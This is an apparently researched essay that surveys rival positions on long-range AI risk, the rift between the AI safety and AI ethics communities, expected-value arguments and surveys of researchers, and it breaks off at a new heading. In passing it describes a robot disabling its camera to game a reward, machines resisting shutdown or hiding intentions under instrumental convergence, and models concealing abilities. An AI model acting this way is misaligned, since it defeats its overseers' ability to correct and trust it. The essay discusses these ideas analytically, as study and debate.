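# Which positions on long-range AI risk prevail among researchers, funders and policymakers

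## What are the rival positions on AI risk, and what would it mean for one to prevail?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which should take priority. Some point to documented harms, such as a health algorithm that under-referred Black patients, or face-analysis software that made more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Others worry most about systems that nobody has built yet, and about what happens if people cannot stop them. The disagreement is more than a decade old, and it matters outside universities because these researchers advise the foundations that decide what to fund and the governments that decide what to regulate.

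### Four positions

The long-range position is the view that priority belongs to catastrophic or extinction-level dangers from AI systems more capable than those now in use. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), often taken to express this position, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't rank that risk above other harms from AI, so someone could sign it and still think discrimination more urgent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, did rank them when Rolling Stone asked him in 2023 about the risks of language models that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had described. He answered that digital intelligence replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro,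 2026) quotes his remark as an example of the view it opposes.

People who hold this position use three terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models every few months.

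Holders of the present-harm position give priority to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites an essay by the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known holder of this position, for the claim that elites dwell on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". That claim is about motives, and the elites' fears could be sound even if it is true. Silva and Oduro instead make an argument about severity, which holders of the long-range position have to answer on its merits. They write that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is counting, and that the accumulated harm to Black communities in health care, hiring and language technology is catastrophic by any reckoning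 that includes those communities.

The sceptical position is that catastrophic scenarios are too unlikely, or too poorly supported, to guide research or policy. Its leading statement is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two computer scientists expect a great deal of AI, which they compare with electricity and the internet, but they object to treating it as something like a separate species. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a repost of a 2024 essay, they call forecasts of extinction "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. There is also no tested theory for calculating the odds, as there is for asteroids, so the forecasts rest on personal judgement.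 Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not burden people, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, on the basis of a number it cannot justify to them. This is a good argument against relying on the estimates, but it does much less to show that the danger is small, and they concede that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act.

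The last position, acceleration-first, is that slowing AI, or losing a race to build it, is the greater danger. President Donald Trump is its most powerful supporter. According to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he has said that predictions of AI killing people "won't happen" and that the country that wins the AI race will have a major advantage. RadarOnline is a tabloid and a weak source for exact quotes. The position also has an online following under the name "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism.

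Acceleration-first and sceptical views often go together, since a person who expects no catastrophe will see mostly drawbacks in delay, but they don't have to. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", the view that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that systems far beyond human ability will quickly follow, and that the world will change very shortly after that. A person who believes all of this could conclude either that everyone should stop or that their own country must get there first.

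Dividing the debate into four positions still simplifies it. Bristow and colleagues list open-source developers, AI security professionals, libertarians and the "majority world" among the groups that a two-camp division leaves out, and many people combine views that supposedly exclude each other. The four positions are best read as different answers to the question of what should come first, and a person may answer differently for research and for law.

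### Positions and communities

A position is also different from a research community. The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations that work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control. Many of them came to the work through concern about long-range risk, and many through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), when an AI system does harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and history that the system reproduces at scale.

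Working on AI safety does not by itself show that a researcher holds the long-range position. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers at ten large conferences dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. An engineer can do any of these just to make a product behave as intended.

The terms used in this debate cause confusion. Bristow and colleagues point out that people who reserve "safety" for extinction imply that a biased system in a police department is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Reserving "ethics" for the other camp is also misleading, because effective altruism is itself a view in moral philosophy. The safety community generally uses "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular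 community.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

For years, writers on AI risk described the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that this distinction conflates four others: whether a researcher studies current AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), immediate effects on society or much later ones (impacts), well-understood problems or speculative ones (certainty), and problems of every size or only very large ones (extremity). Only capabilities and impacts have to do with time, while certainty and extremity are closer to reasons a person might give for choosing one subject over another.

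Separating capabilities from impacts gives four combinations:

| | Effects soon | Effects far off or long-lasting |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use now | A biased algorithm; a self-driving car's crash | Inequality that such algorithms make irreversible; a lasting change in what people regard as private |
| Much more advanced AI systems | A system that can do most office work and costs millions of people their jobs within months of its release | A superintelligent system that ends human control of the future |

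Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about the upper right-hand cell, the long-term effects of today's systems. The usual labels hide this cell, because a researcher who assumes that distant effects come only from advanced systems will never ask what today's systems might do to a society over fifty years. Both dimensions are also spectrums, which include systems somewhat better than today's and effects five or ten years away. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved along the time dimension. Their newsletter, which grew out of a project called AI Snake Oil, used to cover AI's present and near-term effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they renamed it because they now write about the medium term.

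Poorly chosen labels have led to weak arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that AI poses an existential risk, by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as a disagreement about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem already, which the survey could not settle.

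### The danger moves closer

In 2020 the label "long-term" was roughly accurate about timing, because most people who feared advanced AI thought it was a long way off. By late 2026 many of them no longer thought so. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that forecasters who used to place the most extreme danger perhaps a decade ahead now speak of the next few years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further and saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Talk of disaster within months remains unusual even in the safety community.

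The forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, has publicly changed its dates. In November 2025 its members expected AI to transform the world radically "within the next decade", as they wrote with the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). A year later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human research staff than do without it. As recently as August 2026, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%.

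METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, moved them by estimating that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the early dates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. However, METR and Naam mostly looked at different companies, so both could be right about what they measured.

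"Long-range" now refers more to a kind of danger than to a date, regardless of who turns out to be right about 2027. Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme also needs a small change, because their term "impacts" covers both when an effect begins and how long it lasts. For example, a loss of control in 2028 would begin soon but might never end.

Events can at least provide evidence in a dispute about dates. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the premises on which opposing experts disagree, found that disputes over extinction are about what AI will do and what will follow from it, and hardly at all about which outcomes would be desirable. In disputes over AI companionship, the experts differed about values and definitions. The finding about extinction fits the long-range and sceptical positions well. It fits the present-harm position less well, since many of its holders also start from a different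 moral premise, that the people who already carry the heaviest burdens should be helped first.

### Four measures of prevailing

Which position prevails is a question about influence, and even a position that guided every grant and vote could be wrong about AI. A position could also prevail for a decade without closure, the term sociologists of science use for the end of a controversy.

A position's influence shows in at least four places. One is the beliefs people express in surveys and signed statements. Signing a statement takes very little effort, and the beliefs expressed depend heavily on who is asked. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that when a former Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction in September 2026, other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

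Publishing takes more effort, because a paper requires months of work, but papers are hard to classify. Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems and catastrophic or similar risks as safety research. Roytburg and Miller also include robustness and explainability, so their definition covers more papers.

A position can also prevail by attracting more money for grants, salaries and computing time. Bristow and colleagues report that people on the ethics side regularly complain that existential risk draws funds and talent away from present harms, and that people on the safety side just as regularly deny that any such imbalance exists. Budgets are better evidence on this complaint than either side's impression of the other.

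The last measure is what governments establish or enforce. The two differ because a government can create an institute with no powers, or pass a law and never bring a case under it. A position may therefore look more influential in official documents than it is in practice.

The measures can easily give different results, as they did for the long-range position in November 2026. The position looked strong on belief. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, although some of them may have had reasons other than catastrophe. The position looked weak on publication. Silva and Oduro found 28 safety papers mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk among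 the 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, though those papers predate the alarm of 2026 and much safety work never goes to a conference. The position also had little enforcement to show on outside inspection of the companies, the matter its holders cared about most. Mother Jones found that evaluators such as METR still got in only at the companies' discretion.

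## How did the two communities form, and what do they dispute?

The AI safety and AI ethics communities started separately, and for years their members read different papers and went to different conferences. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to questions engineers raised in the mid-twentieth century about controlling machines. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. A few months earlier he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but by November he was telling an audience that the two communities despised each other. Häggström (2024) opens *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* with that story and thinks there is more truth in it than one might wish.

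### From a mailing list to the laboratories

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he came to think that such a system could destroy humanity unless its makers first worked out how to give it goals compatible with human welfare. Nick Bostrom, who moved in the same circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, developed this concern in academic work. He defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience, including Elon Musk.

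Few machine-learning researchers took part in these discussions before January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought together academics, company researchers and writers on existential risk in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the conference called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying research agenda covered job losses and liability for self-driving cars as well as the control of superintelligent systems, so the concerns of both communities could still appear in one document without dispute.

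In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Their example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt, or switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Its makers also have to supervise it on jobs too long to check in full, stop it from putting a wet mop in an electrical socket while it experiments, and make sure that behaviour it learned in an office doesn't become dangerous in a factory. None of these problems requires superintelligence, and machine-learning researchers could run experiments on them. From then on, people could build a career in AI safety without having a settled view about extinction.

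### Audits of working systems

The AI ethics community formed around measurements such as ProPublica's May 2016 test of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Reporters compared its scores with what defendants in a Florida county did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Its maker answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both claims had merit, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness.

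In 2018 researchers who had been meeting at a workshop since 2014 held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT. There, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented an audit of face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8%. Such an audit needs an existing product and real people it has judged, and that requirement shaped what the community accepts as evidence.

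Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, had by then set the two agendas against each other in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a New York Times article published the same week as "Concrete Problems". She argued that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an artificial predator might well be the biggest threat, and that people who already faced discrimination were living with AI's dangers now.

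"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did more than any other paper to define the ethics side. Published at FAccT in March 2021, it asked whether language models could be too big. Its title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together according to the statistics of its training text, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning, and so may trust a text that no one is accountable for. The paper also objected to the energy that large models consume, and to training data too large to document, in which the views of people who dominate the internet crowd out everyone else's.

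Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. She says it fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later, and the published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Many people in AI ethics concluded that a company would punish its own researchers for describing harms its products caused. Bristow and colleagues report a further grievance, that some of the companies that penalised such researchers now invest in the safety side's concerns, or at least claim to take them seriously.

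### The break of 2023

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As evidence that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity", the letter cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, in the same list, "Stochastic Parrots".

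Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell answered within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media. They objected that the rest amounted to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was somewhat unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and job losses, and did propose legal liability for harm caused by AI. But it raised them while arguing for a pause that depended on how powerful a system was, whereas the DAIR statement called for rules on existing products, starting with disclosure of training data and model designs. In Reuters' *AI experts disown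 Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction two months later, on 30 May. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move those risks into the "overton window", the range of opinions that the public will entertain. The quarrel over the pause letter also influenced how they presented the statement.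 In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director Dan Hendrycks listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks that society was already facing, and asked governments to address the danger of extinction too.

That did not satisfy the critics. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that historically the greatest risks from a technology have come from the people who control it. In June, *Nature*'s editors published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the AI Now Institute reposted. The editors feared that the image of an all-powerful machine would drive nations to race for it, which would bring investment to technology firms and weaken the case for regulating them. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Häggström counts among the accelerationists,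 sided on this occasion with the people he calls doomsters. In Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), he complained that the editors had dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

### Documented and conjectural harm

People on the ethics side mainly argue that attention and regulation should go to documented harms, such as discrimination and labour exploitation, before conjectural ones, such as runaway machines. They reason that researchers have measured the harm deployed systems do to identifiable people, while the case for extinction risk rests on inference because nobody has ever observed an extinction.

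The safety side objects to the rule that documented harms come first, because a danger that would leave no survivors could not be documented in time. Hardly anyone there disputes the measurements. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered the editorial along these lines. It faults the journal's editors for failing to consider what would happen if they were wrong, as people who influence public decisions normally must. If the editors were right, a few years of research on extinction would have wasted some money and attention, but if they were wrong, they had helped to silence a warning. This is a strong reply to anyone who would stop the discussion altogether. It does not establish how much attention the discussion deserves, since people can imagine endless catastrophes and a society cannot prepare for all of them.

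The safety side therefore needs a positive reason to take this catastrophe seriously. Häggström gives it in three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world.
2. People can do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers align its goals with human welfare, the machine may develop very different goals and put them first.

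If all three are true, a society that keeps building more capable AI without solving alignment risks disaster. Häggström argues that a machine more intelligent than humans is possible because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. He is less sure about timing. The most respected forecast of 2020 put the decisive breakthrough about three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

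The premise about goals relies on two ideas from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources, protect its goals from alteration and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström admits that this framework is less certain than a mathematical theorem. People also often read too much into the orthogonality thesis. Most conceivable goals may well be bad for humans, but engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random, so the risk depends on which goals their training methods tend to produce.

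Researchers in AI ethics have mostly disputed the premises about capability. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model only recombines text, and if that is right, it is a mistake to describe one as a digital mind. This is a better argument than the comparison with science fiction that often replaced it. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by telling readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Häggström replies that a person in 1920 would have called the 1969 moon landing science fiction.

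### What a 1% chance is worth

A person can think extinction unlikely and still prioritise preventing it on the basis of expected value, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives, about as many as the Second World War killed. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, and very few other uses of public money could match that.

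The obvious objection is that nobody knows where the 1% comes from. Bristow and colleagues list this among the ethics side's standing complaints, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no set of past events resembles extinction by AI applies with full force. The result is only as good as the guess:

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk |
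|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 800 |

Informed people have defended figures across this range. A government cannot decide how to divide a budget using a calculation whose answer can vary by a factor of 100,000.

Defenders of the argument reply that a government which ignores the danger is also relying on a number, zero or very close to it, and has no better basis for it. They can also calculate how small the risk would have to be before a programme stopped being worthwhile. If a programme costs $1 billion and a government will pay $10 million to save a life, roughly the value American agencies use, the programme has to save 100 lives in expectation. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it meets that threshold as long as the chance of extinction is above one in eight million. Someone who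 thinks the 1% figure is absurdly high might still hesitate to put the risk that low.

The weakness in this reply is its assumption that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If it removes only a millionth, the chance of extinction must exceed 1.25% before the money is well spent. Nobody has measured how much any safety programme lowers the risk, and some programmes may raise it. The *Nature* editors thought that talk of all-powerful AI was speeding up a race. The argument from expected value makes a reasonable case for spending some money on research into the danger, including research that would make these estimates more precise, but it doesn't prove that extinction outranks every other concern.

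Some philosophers, called longtermists, also count people who do not exist yet, and hold that the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. On that estimate, cutting the risk by one part in a billion billion would be worth 10^40 lives, and helping the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty would count for almost nothing by comparison. Torres thinks this reasoning could justify atrocities. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, answers that longtermist philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that no significant number of people worry about AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance, but rather because they expect it soon and think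 the danger considerable. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has grown reluctant to use it in public. People who think AI might kill them and their families within years don't need that argument to take the risk seriously.

### Whose harm counts, and who may speak for humanity

Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the safety side's research agenda, which tries to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. They find that the ethics side has prioritarian or egalitarian values, which put the worst-off first. A prioritarian would give more weight to a wrongful arrest in a poor neighbourhood than to an equal harm to a rich person, and could object that adding up 8 billion lives as if they were interchangeable ignores this difference.

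However, extinction would also kill everyone in the poor neighbourhood. A prioritarian who thought it had a 1% chance of happening would have very strong reasons to prevent it, however much extra weight she gave to the worst off. That extra weight can decide the ranking only when the probability is very low, or when the people asked to make sacrifices for prevention are already badly off. In most cases, then, the dispute over whose harm counts depends on the dispute over how likely the catastrophe is. Similarly, Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts far more than about philosophy.

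The two communities also dispute who should have a say in decisions about AI, a question that does not reduce to probability. The pause letter's signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her colleagues agreed, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. They wanted migrants subject to digital border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists and gig workers to have a say. Their argument concerns knowledge as well as fairness. Bristow and colleagues report the suspicion that a group made up largely of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds will overlook problems it has never had, and will describe its own priorities as those of humanity.

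This is a good argument against letting such a group set the agenda alone, but it doesn't settle whether the group's warning is true, because a narrow set of people can notice a real danger. The organisers of the extinction statement instead claimed authority from the eminence of their signatories, who included the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and from public opinion. Their press release mentioned a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Expertise in building AI gives a person some authority on what it may become able to do, but much less on what a society should give up to be safe from it. Ethics researchers face a similar difficulty, since professors who speak for gig workers are not usually gig workers themselves.

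### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres developed the suspicion about the safety side into a history of that side's ideas. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping visions of a future in which humans merge with technology, leave their biology behind and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.

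Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do more or less any intellectual task, has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics (DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the features they think the seven movements share. The movements trace back to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists helped to found. They promise paradise or doom, as a religion might. Their members rank people by intelligence, sometimes with openly racist remarks. Billionaires support them, and their money has helped to start the race for AGI. On this account, the people who warn of extinction and the people who want to accelerate belong to one movement and disagree only about a detail, and companies can use the word "safety" to look responsible while they avoid answering for what their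 products do.

Critics have mainly attacked the bundling. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who want opposite things, share assumptions that outsiders find startling, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But many effective altruists worry about AI and accept none of this, and Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is close to Yudkowsky on the policy that matters most to Yudkowsky. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), criticise the thesis from the left, arguing that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres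 ignore.

The thesis describes the social ties fairly well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the transhumanist scene, and effective altruists paid for much of the early work on AI safety. But the thesis is a weak reason to disbelieve the warnings, because where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. The paper's most useful argument is that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a product against its intended use and such a system has none. Many safety researchers would agree. Häggström himself writes that frontier models are increasingly hard to evaluate because they might hide their abilities.

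### The quarrel as seen from the safety side

Häggström says his loyalties are mostly with AI safety. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected to describe a symmetrical feud. In his experience, safety researchers almost never resent ethicists' work, but demands that they stop talking about extinction do annoy them. He calls it premature, on the evidence then available, to claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms.

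Häggström's sharpest accusation is that Gebru and Torres maliciously shortened a quotation. They cite Hinton's Rolling Stone remark, which ranked bias below the threat from digital intelligence, but leave out its last 14 words: "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Whatever the motive, the omission makes Hinton sound more dismissive of bias than he was.

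Häggström also speculates about why ethicists reject the danger so firmly. Speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator films may come to believe that the subject is silly. People used to seeing social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a catastrophe that would kill both. And longtermist rhetoric may have persuaded them that the danger is thousands of years away. Because ethicists so rarely give arguments, he infers that they have no good ones. That inference is too quick, since "Stochastic Parrots" gives reasons for doubting that language models understand anything, and Lazar and colleagues took the possibility of a rogue AI seriously enough to say that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely, though they denied that it was urgent.

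The asymmetry he found may be real but have a less flattering explanation. In the spring of 2023, the British prime minister's office and the White House were both discussing extinction, and people who already have that kind of attention have little reason to ask anyone else to step aside. Bristow and colleagues also record plenty of contempt in the other direction. Some safety advocates called ethicists' concerns "pet issues" or a fight over status, and some gloated about how much press their side was getting.

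## What do AI researchers believe about long-range risk?

Both sides of the debate over existential risk can cite a survey in which AI researchers seem to agree with them. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Both figures come from large 2024 surveys of people who publish AI research.

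### What AI Impacts asked

Scher's figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its staff write to each author individually, describe the subject only as the future of AI progress, and pay respondents, recently about $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts sent out the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Its main figures appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

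Each respondent answers one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents state the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control version covers only cases where this outcome results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is the general version limited to the next hundred years.

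Every respondent also gets a question about the overall effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist one day, respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

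| Fielded | Researchers | Response rate | Year when high-level machine intelligence becomes 50% likely | Median chance of extinction or similar (general version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | not asked |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts announced the latest round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% probably doesn't reflect a big change of mind. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps straight from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Across the three versions, about 47% gave an answer that high in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. A shift by four or five researchers in every hundred was enough to double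 the median, and because the response rate fell by a third, some of that shift may only reflect who answered.

The mean on the general version in 2024 was 18.3%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, their median is 10% and their mean is 18.6%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but judging how alarmed the profession is as a whole also requires looking at the upper end, where 26% put the chance at a quarter or more.

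Researchers' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, even though ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out in between. The share who put that chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

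### What the London survey asked

O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London (UCL), wanted researchers to state their worries without being led to any particular one, so their survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and in June and July 2024 they emailed a random sample of about 100,000. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

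O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the largest category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3%. They conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The 3% counts only researchers who named existential risk when they could name one thing, so it excludes anyone who thought extinction 20% likely but worried more about unemployment. Narrow categories also kept every figure low. Bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and inequality 3.8%, so by this measure the central concerns of the AI ethics community were named only slightly more often than existential risk. Another 4.0% wrote about alignment and control, for instance about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions without knowing whether its aims match ours. A different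 team might have classified some of those answers as existential risk, but including all of them would have raised the total only to about 7%.

### How one profession gives both answers

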